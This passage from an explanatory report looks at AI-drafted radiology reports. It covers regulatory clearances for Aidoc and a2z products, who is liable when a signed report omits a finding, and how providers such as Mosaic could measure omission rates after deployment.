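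Aidoc (2026) announced in January that the FDA had cleared its CARE Triage software to triage 11 more acute findings on abdominal CT. The software had received a Breakthrough designation in September 2025. In the study that the FDA reviewed, its mean sensitivity for those findings was 97% and its mean specificity was 98%. But triage software doesn't write report text, so its clearance isn't evidence about AI drafts.

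The a2z-Drafter, from the company whose abdominal CT study scored readers against one another's reports, is further along in Europe than in the United States. a2z Radiology AI (2026) says the device is in Class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes under the EU Medical Device Regulation. The radiology company DeepHealth will offer it to European providers. In the United States, a2z has clearance only for triage software, which covers 26 findings on CT of the abdomen and pelvis.

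The European certificate permits sale for a stated purpose, but it doesn't show that radiologists who edit the drafts omit fewer findings than radiologists who write reports without them.

### Who answers for the signed report

All the companies leave the final decision to the radiologist. Mosaic's radiologists review, edit and sign each report, and Aidoc promises to preserve "clinician oversight and final approval". A footnote to a2z's announcement is the most explicit, assigning responsibility for the diagnosis to the interpreting physician, who "independently reviews the complete study".

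The radiologist who signs a report is therefore professionally responsible for it, including any omission that began in the draft. It is less clear how a court would divide liability among the radiologist, the hospital and the developer if a patient were harmed. KG Legal's *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes a legal framework that still does not clearly assign responsibility when medical AI goes wrong. The EU's AI Act classifies most AI medical devices as high-risk and imposes obligations, which take effect in stages, in addition to the rules for medical devices.

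Making the radiologist responsible gives them a reason to check the draft. This may not help Reader B, who believes the check is complete. B and C would both be responsible for the missing nodule, although the draft caused only B's omission. A patient's lawyer would probably struggle to prove this difference, since nobody knows what B would have written without the draft.

The requirement to review the complete study also limits how much time a draft should save. If a hospital set its daily workload assuming a 27% gain, and part of that gain had come from spending less time searching the images, radiologists would struggle to meet the workload and still review each study completely.

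### Monitoring omissions after deployment

The EU's device rules require manufacturers to keep monitoring a product after it goes on sale and to report serious incidents. An omission can be reported only after somebody discovers it, so incident reporting has the same weakness as counting addenda. In their announcements, Mosaic, Aidoc and a2z mention no requirement from a regulator or radiology society to measure an omission rate. The companies and hospitals largely have to design that check themselves.

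Mosaic tracks how often radiologists keep or change drafted findings and how long they take to sign, partly to detect over-reliance. A radiologist who signs hundreds of CT drafts unchanged, each within a minute, would stand out. But a high acceptance rate can also mean the drafts are good, as in Hong's second study. Neither measure identifies a particular missed finding.

Kottler described a fuller method to Hall. A language model extracts the findings from signed reports and compares them with the AI output. Mosaic can do this for very large numbers of reports. A radiologist then checks a sample of the cases where the two agree and a sample where they disagree, and Mosaic extrapolates the results to the rest. Kottler acknowledged that the automated comparison alone doesn't measure sensitivity, because no clinician has confirmed the findings.

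The sample of reports that agree with the draft is the important one for finding omissions. Reader B's report agrees with the draft, so the comparison would count it as a success even though both omit the nodule. A reviewer could find the nodule by searching the X-ray, preferably before reading the report.

Such omissions may be rare, so the sample has to be large. Suppose 1% of reports written without drafts contain a serious omission, and Mosaic wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5% with drafts. Its reviewers would have to reread about 7,700 examinations reported with drafts and another 7,700 reported without them. At three minutes per X-ray, that would take nearly 800 hours, or about 12 minutes for each radiologist in Radiology Partners' network. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day would need five months to accumulate that many. Kottler argues that private practices can monitor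 AI at scale, which is plausible for a group as large as Radiology Partners, but small practices would probably have to pool their results.

Software can narrow the search for missed findings by flagging reports that contradict a separate AI reading. *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023) describes an earlier hospital system that sent a scan to manual review if the software detected an urgent finding, the report was negative and the radiologist hadn't opened the software's result. Among more than 111,000 CT scans, 46 met these conditions, and reviewers confirmed a missed finding in 26 of them.

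This check finds some omissions efficiently, since more than half of the reviews caught one, but it can't find those the software also missed. With AI drafts, the hospital would need a different model for the check, because the model that left the nodule out of Reader B's draft would probably miss it again when checking B's report.
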